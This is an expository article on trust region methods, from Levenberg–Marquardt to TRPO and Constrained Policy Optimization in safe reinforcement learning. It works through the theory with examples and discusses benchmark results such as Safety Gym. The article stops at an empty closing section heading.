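# Trust region methods in numerical optimization and safe reinforcement learning

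## Trust regions in numerical optimization, and the basics of reinforcement learning

A trust region method solves an optimization problem in steps and limits each step to the neighborhood in which a simplified model of the problem is reliable. The function to be minimized might be the error of a curve fitted to measurements, or the weight of a beam that must carry a given load. It is too complicated to minimize directly, so the method builds a simple approximation around its current best guess, finds the approximation's lowest point within a certain distance, and checks whether the real function decreased as much as the approximation predicted. The next step may be longer if the prediction was good, and must be shorter if it was bad.

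Numerical analysts developed trust region methods between the 1940s and the 1980s. In 2015, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) added limits on unwanted side effects in 2017. Both algorithms are based on proofs, one about steady improvement and the other about staying close to a safety limit. A system with both properties could learn on real equipment and around people, which makes the algorithms interesting for safety. However, the proofs hold only under conditions that the working programs don't fully meet. This section starts with the older theory, which shows what a trust region can guarantee when its assumptions hold.

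### Why a local model misleads

Suppose the task is to minimize f(x), where x is a list of numbers. At the current point a program can compute the value of f, its gradient g (the slope in each direction) and often its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes). These give a quadratic model of f around x:

m(p) = f(x) + gᵀp + ½ pᵀBp

Here p is the step away from x, and B is the Hessian or an approximation to it. According to Nocedal and Wright's textbook chapter *Trust-Region Methods*, the error shrinks with the square of the step length for a general B, and with the cube if B is the exact Hessian. With the exact Hessian, halving a short step cuts the error to about an eighth. The error also grows quickly as steps get longer, and the derivatives at x contain no information about a bend in f farther away.

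Newton's method does not account for this. It takes the step p = −B⁻¹g to the point where the slope of the model is zero. Close to a minimum, this roughly doubles the number of correct digits at each iteration. Further away it can fail badly, as Moré and Sorensen (1982) explain in *Newton's Method*. Because the step depends only on where the model is flat, it can lead to a maximum or a saddle point as readily as to a minimum. And if f curves downward in some direction, the quadratic model falls without limit in that direction, so it has no minimum.

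One remedy, the line search approach, is to alter B until the model has a minimum, take the direction to that minimum, and then search along the line for a good step length. The trust region approach keeps the model unchanged but restricts the region where it is used. A single calculation then gives both the direction and length of the step, and shrinking the region usually changes the direction too. Nocedal and Wright illustrate the difference with a curved valley that has the current point at one end and the minimum at the other. The line search direction points across the bend and reduces the objective only a little at any step length, while the trust region step reduces it considerably more.

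### One iteration

After building the model, the method minimizes m(p) over all steps p no longer than Δ, the radius of the trust region. Because the region is bounded, this subproblem always has a solution, even if the model has no lower bound. Yuan (2015), in *Recent advances in trust region algorithms*, counts the ability to use downward-curving models among the main advantages of trust region methods over line searches.

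Then comes the ratio test. The program evaluates f at the trial point and computes

ρ = [f(x) − f(x + p)] / [m(0) − m(p)]

which is the actual reduction divided by the predicted one. The denominator cannot be negative, since staying put (p = 0) was one of the options. A negative ρ therefore means that f went up.

The ratio determines whether to accept the step and how large the next region should be. In Nocedal and Wright's version, the method accepts the step if ρ exceeds a small threshold η, and otherwise stays at x and tries again. If ρ is below ¼, the radius shrinks to a quarter of its size. If ρ is above ¾ and the step reached the edge of the region, the radius doubles, up to a fixed maximum. Otherwise the radius stays the same. (A step that stopped short of the edge gives no reason to enlarge the region, because the radius did not limit it.) Other constants can be used. The online NEOS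 Guide's *Trust-Region Methods* gives 10⁻⁴ as a typical η, whereas Yuan's typical settings in *A review of trust region algorithms for optimization* use zero and also permit halving the radius after a poor step.

### A worked example

Take f(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2, a curve with two equally deep valleys at x = −1 and x = 1 and a hump between them at x = 0. Start on the hump's right flank, at x = 0.4. There f = −0.0736, the slope is −0.336 and the second derivative is −0.52, so the model is

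m(p) = −0.0736 − 0.336p − 0.26p²

The pure Newton step is −0.646, which moves left to x = −0.246 and raises f to −0.029. The step lands on the maximum of the model, and the method is converging toward the top of the hump.

A trust region method that halves Δ after a failure does the following from the same point, starting with Δ = 1.

| x | Δ | Step | Predicted reduction | Actual reduction | Ratio | Result |
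|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | +1 | 0.596 | −0.054 | −0.09 | reject, halve Δ |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.233 | 0.167 | 0.72 | accept, keep Δ |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.120 | 0.0102 | 0.0086 | 0.84 | accept, keep Δ |
| 1.0196 | 0.5 | −0.019 | 0.00038 | 0.00039 | 1.02 | accept, keep Δ |

The first trial step goes in the right direction but overshoots the minimum and lands at x = 1.4, where f is rising again. The model doesn't include this rise because a quadratic with negative curvature keeps decreasing. With half the radius, the step reaches x = 0.9 and achieves 72% of the predicted decrease. From there f curves upward and the Newton step fits well inside the trust region, so the method becomes Newton's method. Two more steps bring x to 1.0006.

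If the radius had shrunk to a quarter instead, the second trial would have gone only to 0.65, with a ratio of 0.93, and the radius would have doubled again. The method would have taken different steps to the same valley.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Optimization researchers unfortunately call this kind of method "globally convergent". *Nonlinear Stepsize Control, Trust Regions and Regularizations for Unconstrained Optimization* (Toint, 2013) uses the term to mean that the method reaches a local solution from any starting point, not that it finds the lowest point overall. If we add 0.1x to the example, the left valley becomes much deeper than the right one (−0.35 against −0.15), but the method, starting at 0.4, still steps right and settles in the shallow valley.

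The theorems do not require an exact solution of the subproblem either. They need each step to do about as well as a very simple one, the step to the Cauchy point. This is the lowest point of the model along the direction of steepest descent, within the region. It costs almost nothing to compute, and it reduces the model by at least

½ ‖g‖ · min(Δ, ‖g‖/‖B‖)

Any step inside the region that achieves a fixed fraction of the Cauchy reduction is good enough.

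For a small radius, the model's error is at most proportional to Δ², while the predicted reduction is at least proportional to Δ times the length of the gradient. The ratio ρ therefore approaches 1 as Δ shrinks, as long as the gradient stays away from zero, and the method eventually stops shrinking the region. Because the radius then stays above some positive value, each successful step lowers f by at least a fixed amount, which cannot continue forever if f has a lower bound. So the gradient must come arbitrarily close to zero. It converges to zero if η is positive, but only the weaker result is guaranteed if η is zero. Yuan mentions an example of the latter case in which the method cycles near three points, two of which have nonzero gradients. He considers the weaker result sufficient in practice, since a program stops as soon as the gradient falls below its tolerance.

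A flat point might still be a saddle or the top of a hump, and there a trust region method has an advantage over a line search. In the example, a line search started exactly at x = 0 stops at once because the slope is zero. A trust region method that uses the exact Hessian and solves its subproblem nearly exactly detects that the model curves downward and steps to one side. Moré and Sorensen show that if such a method settles on an isolated point, f does not curve downward there. This is the only convergence result they list that Newton's method with a line search lacks.

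These results require that the gradient of f not change abruptly (technically, that it be Lipschitz continuous), that the matrices B stay bounded, and that f have a lower bound. They also require that the program can compute f accurately, which is so natural in this setting that textbooks hardly mention it. The ratio test depends completely on this accuracy. In the third row of the table, the actual reduction is 0.0086. If the two values of f carried random errors of 0.01 each, the measured ratio could be anywhere from about −1 to almost 3, and the test would be close to useless. In reinforcement learning, the errors are usually this large relative to the reduction being measured.

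### From Levenberg to the name "trust region"

The trust region method is about four decades older than its name. In 1944 Levenberg was working on nonlinear least squares, the problem of fitting a curved formula to data. The usual procedure replaced the formula with a linear approximation around a trial solution, and it could break down if the new solution was too far from the trial one. Levenberg damped the step by penalizing its size. Morrison arrived at a similar idea in 1960 while computing missile trajectories from radar and optical observations. According to Conn, Gould and Toint (2001), in *Bibliographical database for the book Trust Region Methods*, his program limited how much any variable could change in one iteration. Few people noticed, apparently because the paper appeared in conference proceedings. Marquardt's 1963 paper made the approach popular, and the result is known as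 the Levenberg–Marquardt method.

Levenberg's penalty and a limit on step length look like different devices, but they produce the same steps. A step p solves the trust region subproblem exactly when some number λ ≥ 0 satisfies

(B + λI)p = −g

with B + λI free of negative curvature, p no longer than Δ, and λ equal to zero unless p reaches the edge of the region. The number λ is the weight of a penalty on the squared step length. In the example, a radius of 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1.192 and a radius of 1 to λ = 0.856. What differs is the quantity the user controls, and a radius is usually easier to interpret than a penalty weight. The same choice between a limit and a penalty comes back in reinforcement learning.

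Powell's work from 1970 onward supplied the sufficient decrease condition and the first convergence proof. Sorensen's 1982 article *Newton's method with a model trust region modification* analyzed the subproblem thoroughly. Fletcher's name "restricted step method" was also in use then, and Yuan credits Moré's 1983 survey, *Recent developments in algorithms and software for trust-region methods*, with making "trust region" the standard term. Moré called the software of the day "amazingly free of ad-hoc decisions". The monograph by Conn, Gould and Toint (2000) was the first book on the subject and remains its comprehensive reference.

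Later theory also addressed the region's shape. A sphere is a poor choice if f is far more sensitive to some variables than to others, because the model fails much sooner in the sensitive directions. Nocedal and Wright recommend an ellipse that is short in directions where f changes fast and long where it changes slowly, so that the model is about equally reliable all along the edge. Uneven sensitivity is central in reinforcement learning, where a small change to a neural network's parameters can alter its behavior completely or hardly at all. This is a reason to measure the step by the change in behavior.

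### The terms of reinforcement learning

An agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, starts in a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. If the probability of each possible new state depends only on the current state and action, the process is a Markov decision process. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. In modern systems, a neural network computes these probabilities, and learning means adjusting the network.

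The quantity to improve is the return, the expected discounted sum of rewards:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that scales down each later reward. A reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps. Reinforcement learning maximizes its objective J, whereas numerical optimization usually minimizes f.

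Improving a policy π requires knowing which actions are better than its usual behavior. The advantage A(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, minus the expected return from following π from s onward. If braking leads to a return of 12 and accelerating to 8, and the policy chooses each half the time, the average return is 10 and the advantages are +2 and −2. The advantages in a state always average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

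A trust region for policies needs a measure of distance between probability distributions, and two are in common use. The total variation (TV) distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. The KL divergence of q from p is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all actions. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and the new one with 0.9 and 0.1. The TV distance is 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.51 with the old policy as p and 0.37 with the new one as p, so the order matters. By Pinsker's inequality, the square of the TV distance is at most half the KL divergence, so a limit on KL divergence also limits TV distance. Since a policy has a separate distribution for every state, a limit on the whole policy must apply either to the state where the distance is largest or to an average over states.

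Safety requirements can be expressed in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which has one or more costs with limits in addition to the reward. The task is to maximize J(π) while keeping the expected discounted total of each cost, J_C(π), at or below its limit d. For example, a delivery robot might receive a reward for each parcel it delivers and incur a cost of 1 for each collision. The limit applies to the average over runs, so if we ignore discounting, a robot that has ten collisions in one run out of a hundred and none in the others meets a limit of 0.1 per run.

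A bad step has far worse consequences in reinforcement learning than in numerical optimization. In the worked example, the rejected step to 1.4 wasted only one evaluation of a formula. J has no formula, so finding out how good a new policy is requires running it many times, because the outcomes vary. A walking robot with a bad policy falls down during these runs. Costs in a CMDP also have to be measured by running the policy, so measuring a new policy's collision rate means letting collisions happen.

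The damage can also last. The data for the next update come from the states that the current policy visits, and after a bad update it may visit states where hardly any action earns a reward. Such data contain little information about how to recover. The engineer can restore a saved copy of the old policy, but only after noticing the problem, which again takes runs. TRPO therefore relies more on keeping each step small beforehand than on testing it afterwards. Its radius δ, a limit on KL divergence, stays fixed throughout training.

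## Trust Region Policy Optimization and its improvement guarantee

To know in advance how small a step must be, one needs a formula that connects a change in the policy to a change in the return. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, used one that holds for any two policies. If π is the old policy and π′ the new one, then

J(π′) = J(π) + E[A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + …]

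Here A is the advantage under the old policy, but the average is over the states and actions that occur under the new policy. To prove the identity, let V(s) be the old policy's expected return from state s. On average, A(sₜ, aₜ) equals rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), and when we add the discounted terms, every V cancels except the first. The sum is the new policy's total discounted reward minus V(s₀), and V(s₀) averages to J(π).

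The identity is exact but hard to use, because finding out which states the new policy visits requires running it. The surrogate gets around this by using the old policy's states:

L(π′) = J(π) + Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ π′(a|s) A(s, a)

where ρ(s) is the discounted number of visits that the old policy makes to state s. A program can estimate L for any candidate policy from data it already has. At the old policy, L equals J and has the same slope, so it corresponds to the quadratic model in numerical optimization: accurate for small changes, and possibly very wrong for large ones.

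Suppose a robot at a fork takes the road 99% of the time, for a reward of 0, and a ridge path 1% of the time. On the ridge it always walks, for a reward of 1. If it ran there, it would fall, for a reward of −10. Ignoring discounting, its return is 0.01. Suppose an update then raises both the probability of taking the ridge and the probability of running on it by a. (A neural network can easily change this way, since the same parameters affect its behavior in both places.) The surrogate calculates the loss from falls using the old 1% probability of taking the ridge, so it equals 0.01 + 0.89a, while the true return is 0.01 + 0.89a − 11a². With a = 0.02, the values are 0.028 and 0.023, both above the original 0.01. With a = 0.1, the surrogate rises to 0.099, but the true return falls to −0.011.

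### Conservative policy iteration

The most obvious update is to choose the action with the highest advantage in every state. This never lowers the return if the advantages are exact, but with estimated values it can lower the return by up to 2γ/(1−γ) times the largest estimation error, or 198 times the error if γ = 0.99.

Kakade and Langford proposed a more cautious update, conservative policy iteration. In every state, the new policy follows the greedy choice with probability α and the old policy otherwise. The greedy choice may be wrong in some states, as long as it is better on average over the states the old policy visits. They proved that the return then changes by at least a gain proportional to α minus a penalty roughly proportional to α², so a small enough α always improves the return.

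Their algorithm also allows for sampling error by estimating the average advantage from a calculated number of runs and subtracting a margin for error before setting α. It stops when the advantage is too small to act on. The user chooses beforehand the probability that every update improves the return. The steps can be tiny, however. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.1 on the average advantage, the smallest α is about 0.00008, so the new policy makes the greedy choice about once in 12,000 decisions. Mixing is also awkward with neural networks, because a mixture of two networks is not a single network and each update adds another network.

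### The theorem and its proof

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound from mixtures to any two policies. Let α now be the TV distance between the old and new policies in the state where it is largest, and let ε be the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. Then

J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − [4εγ/(1−γ)²] α²

The squared TV distance is never larger than the KL divergence, so it follows that

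J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − C · KLmax(π, π′), with C = 4εγ/(1−γ)²

where KLmax is the KL divergence in the state where it is largest.

The proof compares the two policies by running them on the same random numbers. If the TV distance between two distributions is at most α, one can sample from both jointly so that the samples agree with probability at least 1 − α. As long as the two policies have chosen the same actions, they are in the same state, and the surrogate has no error. The probability that they have disagreed at least once by step t is at most tα.

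An error takes two disagreements between the policies, one that leads to a different state and one in that state, which is why α is squared in the theorem's penalty. If the new policy acted just like the old one after the first disagreement, its average advantage would be zero in every state. Its average advantage in any state is at most 2αε in size, because only the actions on which the policies differ contribute. The difference between the two runs at step t is therefore at most 4αε times tα, and the discounted sum of these bounds over all steps is exactly the penalty. The error of 11a² in the ridge example has the same structure.

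The guarantee of steady improvement follows quickly. Call the right-hand side of the KL bound M(π′). For the old policy the divergence is zero, so M(π) = J(π). If the algorithm picks the policy that maximizes M, then

J(π′) ≥ M(π′) ≥ M(π) = J(π)

The return can never go down. A program doesn't have to find the maximum of M to guarantee this, since any policy π′ with M(π′) ≥ J(π) is enough. But an algorithm that never changes its policy also satisfies the inequality. *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and Wen, 2019) points out that the bound alone does not prove convergence to a good policy.

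### How large a guaranteed step can be

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600, and a KL step of 0.01 incurs a penalty of 396. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 100, so no improvement could offset the penalty. Setting ε to 1 is a modest assumption, because advantages in such a problem could be as large as 100.

The theorem guarantees improvement only if the surrogate rises by more than the penalty. Since the average advantage in any state is at most 2αε, the surrogate can rise by at most 200α, which is at most about 141 times the square root of the KL divergence. This exceeds the penalty only if the divergence is below about 0.000013, nearly 800 times smaller than 0.01. *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies* (Sun, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) restates the theorem with the sharper form of Pinsker's inequality, which halves C to 19,800. The penalty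 at a divergence of 0.01 is then 198, still more than any possible return, and the divergence must be below about 0.00005 for the surrogate's rise to exceed the penalty.

### From the theorem to the program

Steps this small are useless in practice. Schulman and colleagues considered using a smaller penalty weight, but found it hard to choose one that worked reliably, so they replaced the penalty with a limit. TRPO maximizes the surrogate over policies whose KL divergence from the old policy is at most δ. This change removes the central step of the proof, which relied on the penalty to ensure that the gain in the surrogate was larger than its possible error. Under a fixed limit, the error can be much larger than the gain.

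*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016) derives the guarantee that TRPO retains, which is a limit on how much one update can lower the return. Even with exact advantages, this limit is √(2δ)γε/(1−γ)², where ε is now the new policy's largest average advantage in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound is 1,400, which is uninformative in a problem where the return lies between 0 and 100. Reducing it to 1 would require a δ of about 0.000000005.

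A fixed δ also ignores the size of the advantages. C is proportional to ε, so the theorem requires smaller steps where a single action can do a lot of damage, but TRPO allows the same δ whether the worst action has an advantage of −1 or −1,000. Sun and colleagues argue for this reason that limiting the divergence is not enough when advantages vary greatly. This is a serious gap for safety, because a dangerous mistake appears in this framework as a rare action with a very large negative advantage.

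TRPO also limits the average KL divergence over visited states rather than the maximum, because limiting the maximum would require a separate constraint for every state, which is impractical. But the coupling argument holds only if the two policies agree with high probability in every state, including those the new policy visits more often than the old one did. In the example, about 1% of the states the robot visits are on the ridge. An average limit of 0.01 would therefore allow it to go from never running there to running half the time, even though the divergence on the ridge would be 0.69.

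The theorem also assumes exact advantages, while TRPO estimates them from runs. The simpler of its two sampling schemes, "single path", runs the old policy and adds up the rewards that follow each action. The other, "vine", returns a simulator to selected states and tries several actions from each, using the same random numbers so that differences between the outcomes reflect the actions more than chance. Vine gives much more accurate estimates, but it cannot be used on a physical robot, which cannot be restarted from any chosen state. With either scheme, the estimated surrogate can rise while the true one falls. Schulman and colleagues left estimation error out of their analysis and noted that Kakade and Langford's treatment of it would carry over. Achiam derived the correction, which TRPO does not include, as an additional penalty proportional to the largest estimation error in each state.

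Finally, the program has to solve the constrained problem for a network with thousands of parameters. It replaces the surrogate with a linear approximation, with gradient g, and the average KL divergence with a quadratic one, ½xᵀHx, where x is the change in the parameters. The best step is then

x = √(2δ / gᵀH⁻¹g) · H⁻¹g

The direction H⁻¹g is the natural policy gradient, which *A Natural Policy Gradient* (Kakade, 2002) introduced to reinforcement learning. The ordinary gradient depends on how the designer parameterizes the policy. Kakade instead measured distance by the change in action probabilities, using the Fisher information matrix H, which makes the trust region an ellipse. In one of his examples, with two states, the ordinary gradient stalled for a long time because it made the policy almost stop visiting the better state, while the natural gradient found the best policy about ten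 million times faster.

The network that Schulman and colleagues used on Atari games had 33,500 parameters, so H would have more than a billion entries. TRPO avoids building H by using the conjugate gradient method, which approximates H⁻¹g from a series of products of H with vectors. Ten iterations were sufficient. This approximation has little effect on the proof, which doesn't require an exact maximum. The linear and quadratic approximations matter more, because a step based on them can exceed the KL limit or even lower the surrogate.

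A line search guards against both. The program tries the full step and shortens it until the estimated surrogate improves and the average KL divergence is within δ. Schulman and colleagues report that without this check, the algorithm occasionally took steps that caused "a catastrophic degradation of performance". OpenAI's *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, a documentation page for its teaching code, says that the full step usually passes, and that when it doesn't, shortening it once is usually enough.

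### The experiments of 2015

Because TRPO lacks a useful guarantee, the evidence for it is experimental. Schulman and colleagues trained three simulated robots (a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker), with δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 throughout. They also included cart-pole, the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Averaged over five runs, both versions of TRPO learned all the tasks, and no other method tested found better solutions.

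The most informative comparison was with the natural policy gradient, which moves in the same direction as TRPO but fixes the penalty weight, so the policy changes by a different amount at each update. Schulman and colleagues tried a range of step sizes and kept the best, but the method succeeded only on cart-pole and the swimmer, and never learned to move the hopper or the walker forward. A fixed limit on KL divergence was therefore much more reliable than a fixed penalty, although the theorem's improvement guarantee applied to neither.

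Cart-pole was also the only task in "Trust Region Policy Optimization" for which the maximum KL divergence could be computed. Limiting the maximum instead of the average made learning somewhat slower but otherwise gave similar results, which the paper took as support for using the average. This is weak evidence for larger problems, since the cart-pole policy had just six parameters, which left it little room to change drastically in one rare state while staying the same elsewhere.

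TRPO also learned to play seven Atari games from screen images. With the better of its two versions counted for each game, it beat deep Q-learning, the best-known game-playing method of the time, on four of them. It scored 7,732 against 1,952 on Q*bert, but only 34 against 168 on Breakout. A method that combined planning with supervised training beat TRPO on all seven. Each TRPO score came from a single run, and results varied substantially between runs. TRPO's achievement in 2015 was that one algorithm could learn both to walk and to play games with the same δ.

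Schulman and colleagues concluded that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement". But their robot learning curves are averages over five runs, and an average can rise steadily while individual runs drop sharply. Someone who wants to train a real robot would need to know how often such drops happen and how deep they are.

### Restoring the ratio test

TRPO has no equivalent of the classical ratio test. Its line search checks the surrogate estimated from the same data used to compute the step. The search can therefore correct errors in the linear and quadratic approximations, but not errors in the surrogate. TRPO then runs the new policy only to collect data for the next update, and if the return has fallen, it still keeps that policy and the same δ.

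Zhao and colleagues used these runs for a ratio test. The exact version of their method uses the change in the surrogate as the predicted improvement, and its rules for accepting steps and adjusting the radius are much like the classical ones. They proved that the return converges to the best possible value if there are finitely many states and actions, the returns are exact, and the starting distribution includes every state. The proof follows the classical one and uses the 2015 theorem to bound the surrogate's error.

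The ratio is very noisy when computed from sampled returns, so the practical version, STRO, adds the standard deviation of the measured returns to the denominator. This makes the ratio small when the difference could easily be due to chance. STRO also collects more data from the old policy after a rejection before trying again. After four rejections in a row, it accepts the best of the rejected candidates.

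These provisions help only partly. A larger denominator cannot change the sign of the ratio, and in the robot experiments STRO accepted a policy whenever its measured return was higher than the old one's. Each measurement used 2,048 time steps, or about two episodes in a task such as HalfCheetah, where an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a higher return can easily be due to chance. The forced acceptance after four rejections can also replace the current policy with one that performed worse.

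Over five runs per task, STRO's best average return was higher than TRPO's on six of nine simulated robot tasks, equal on one and slightly lower on two. On HalfCheetah, STRO reached 2,985 and TRPO reached 1,406. But STRO also takes several smaller steps within each update and adjusts the randomness of the policy separately, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the ratio test. Best average returns also do not measure how often training made a policy worse. A physical robot would have to follow a bad policy for 2,048 steps before STRO could reject it.

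## Constrained Policy Optimization and limits on expected cost

A guarantee that the return never falls would not make learning safe. A delivery robot may increase its return by learning to take corners at full speed, and so collide more often. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) rejects steady improvement as a definition of safety because a single return mixes how well the agent does its task with how much harm it does. If the reward includes a penalty for harm, nobody can work out before training which penalty weight will produce the required level of safety, and even the right weight does not limit harm while the agent is still learning.

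They therefore recommend separate costs with limits, as in a CMDP. Achiam, Held and colleagues had extended TRPO to this setting two years earlier, in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). They presented CPO as the first general-purpose algorithm to guarantee that every policy during training, not just the final one, nearly meets the limits. A new bound determines how far a policy may exceed them.

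### The average-divergence bound

TRPO's theorem uses the divergence in the state where the two policies differ most, while the program limits only the average. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound that uses the average. For any old policy π and new policy π′,

J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − [2γε/(1−γ)²] · D

where D is the TV distance between the policies, averaged over the states the old policy visits. To find ε, take the new policy's average advantage in each state and pick the largest in absolute size. The same argument limits the cost from above:

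J_C(π′) ≤ L_C(π′) + [2γε_C/(1−γ)²] · D

Here L_C is the surrogate for the cost, and ε_C is the counterpart of ε for cost advantages.

The proof first shows that the surrogate's error is at most ε times the total change in state visits, because the surrogate weights each state by the old policy's visits. It then limits that change by considering runs that follow the old policy to some state and the new policy from there on. Switching policies shifts the probabilities of the next state by at most twice the TV distance between the policies in that state, and following the new policy afterwards cannot enlarge the shift. Because the old policy reached the state, the bound averages the TV distance over the old policy's visits only. In the ridge example, the update sends an additional fraction a of runs onto the ridge, where the new policy's average advantage is −11a, so the error has size a × 11a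 = 11a².

However, the bound still depends on the worst state through ε and ε_C. These terms depend on what the new policy would do in states that the old policy may rarely reach.

A limit of δ on the average KL divergence keeps D at or below √(δ/2). Proposition 1 follows, which is Achiam's 2016 limit on how much a TRPO update can lower the return. Proposition 2 is the counterpart for costs and the safety guarantee. If the update also keeps the surrogate cost at or below the limit d, then

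J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ)γε_C/(1−γ)²

The bound starts from d rather than the old policy's cost, so violations cannot build up from one update to the next as long as each update has a feasible step. But the permitted excess is very large. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it is about 1,400 times ε_C, so an ε_C of 0.1 allows an excess of 140. If the cost is at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted total above 100, so the guarantee excludes nothing. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which raises the factor to about 5,600.

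"Constrained Policy Optimization" also describes an update that guarantees that the return never falls and the cost stays within the limit, provided the first policy is safe. The update penalizes divergence in both the objective and the constraint. As with TRPO, these penalties would make the steps too small to be practical, so CPO replaces them with a trust region.

### How CPO computes a step

Let x be the change in the network's parameters, g the gradient of the surrogate return and b the gradient of the surrogate cost. Let c = J_C(π) − d, which is negative if the current policy is below the limit. CPO uses TRPO's quadratic approximation of the KL divergence and solves

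maximize gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

If a feasible step exists, the solution has the form x = (1/λ)H⁻¹(g − νb), where λ sets the length of the step and ν acts as a penalty weight on the cost. The algorithm finds λ and ν by solving a small dual problem, which has one more variable for each additional constraint. With a single cost constraint, an exact formula gives both numbers.

An example with two parameters illustrates the possible outcomes. Let H be the identity matrix and δ = 0.5, so a step has length at most 1. The return has gradient g = (1, 1), so it rises equally with both parameters, while the cost has gradient b = (1, 0) and rises only with the first.

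| Current cost | Step | Predicted change in return | Predicted new cost | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 below limit | (0.71, 0.71) | +1.41 | 0.79 below limit | 0 |
| 0.2 below limit | (0.20, 0.98) | +1.18 | at limit | 0.80 |
| 0.5 above limit | (−0.50, 0.87) | +0.37 | at limit | 1.58 |
| 1.5 above limit | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.5 above limit | recovery step |

When the expected cost is far below the limit, CPO takes the same step as TRPO. Near the limit, it moves mainly in the direction that leaves the cost unchanged. If no step within the trust region can bring the cost down to the limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which lowers the cost as fast as possible and ignores the reward.

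A line search then shortens the step until the estimated surrogate cost and the KL divergence are within their limits. As in TRPO, this search cannot detect errors in the surrogate itself. Because CPO targets a cost exactly at the limit, even small random errors will put the true cost above that limit roughly half the time.

Achiam and colleagues expected such errors and added a safety margin, which they call cost shaping. A separate network learns to predict the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps (5 or 20, depending on the robot). The program adds this probability to the cost and keeps the sum below the limit, so the true cost should be lower. Shaping also provides a warning before a violation, when the plain cost is still zero.

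### The Circle and Gather tests

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks, Circle and Gather, with three simulated agents: a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running along a wide circle but incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a narrow central strip. In Gather, it earns a reward of 10 for each apple it picks up and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. They tested the humanoid only in Circle.

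The main comparison was with primal-dual optimization, a Lagrangian method that used the same trust region steps. After each update, it adds 0.01 times the current excess cost to the penalty weight. An excess of 20 raises the weight by only 0.2 per update, and the violations continue while the weight grows. CPO calculates the weight from scratch at every update.

CPO kept the cost close to the limit on all five combinations of agent and task, and almost exactly at the limit for the point mass. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. With the ant in Circle, its cost was acceptable until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose sharply. Starting with a weight of 1,000 prevented violations for the point mass, but it could reduce the return substantially. Fixed penalties did even worse in the ant's Circle task, where a weight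 of 1 led to very high costs and a weight of 5 kept the ant from learning to earn any reward.

These results favor CPO somewhat more than they should. Except for the point mass in Gather, the curves in the main comparison show the shaped cost, which CPO controls, rather than the true cost. In a separate test that measured the true cost, shaping made up for almost all of CPO's errors, and CPO came close to the limit even without shaping.

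### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues tested CPO on harder problems. Their benchmark, Safety Gym, has 18 environments with constraints, one for each combination of three robots, three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing buttons, pushing a box) and two densities of obstacles. The obstacles' positions change at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot memorize a safe route. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, and the limit was an average cost of 25 per episode.

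The table gives averages over all 18 environments, with three runs in each. Ray and colleagues scaled the results so that PPO, a successor of TRPO, scores 1 when trained without constraints. A violation of 0 means the final policy met the limit, and 1 means it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
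| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO eliminated less than half of the excess cost. With Doggo, a four-legged robot, its violation was 1.065, so the constraint did not reduce the violation relative to unconstrained PPO. The Lagrangian methods met the limit in almost every case, but their returns were much lower. TRPO-Lagrangian kept a third of PPO's return on average and only 5% with Doggo, which hardly learned the tasks. Unconstrained TRPO had both the highest return and the largest violation, as one would expect if a higher return does not indicate greater safety.

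Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and note that their result contradicts the 2017 result. Joshua Achiam was first author of the CPO paper and a co-author of the benchmark, so hostility to the method is unlikely to explain the failure. But the benchmark left out cost shaping, which CPO uses to protect against these errors. Ray and colleagues also tuned all the algorithms by hand and warn that better settings may exist.

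The difference probably arises because a Lagrangian method corrects systematic errors. Its penalty weight keeps rising while the measured cost is above the limit, whatever the cause. If CPO's surrogate underestimates the cost of each step, the same error recurs at every update and the measured cost stays above the limit.

All these algorithms learn only from fresh runs of the current policy and build no model of the environment. Ray and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation, because "they must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

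### Staying away from the limit

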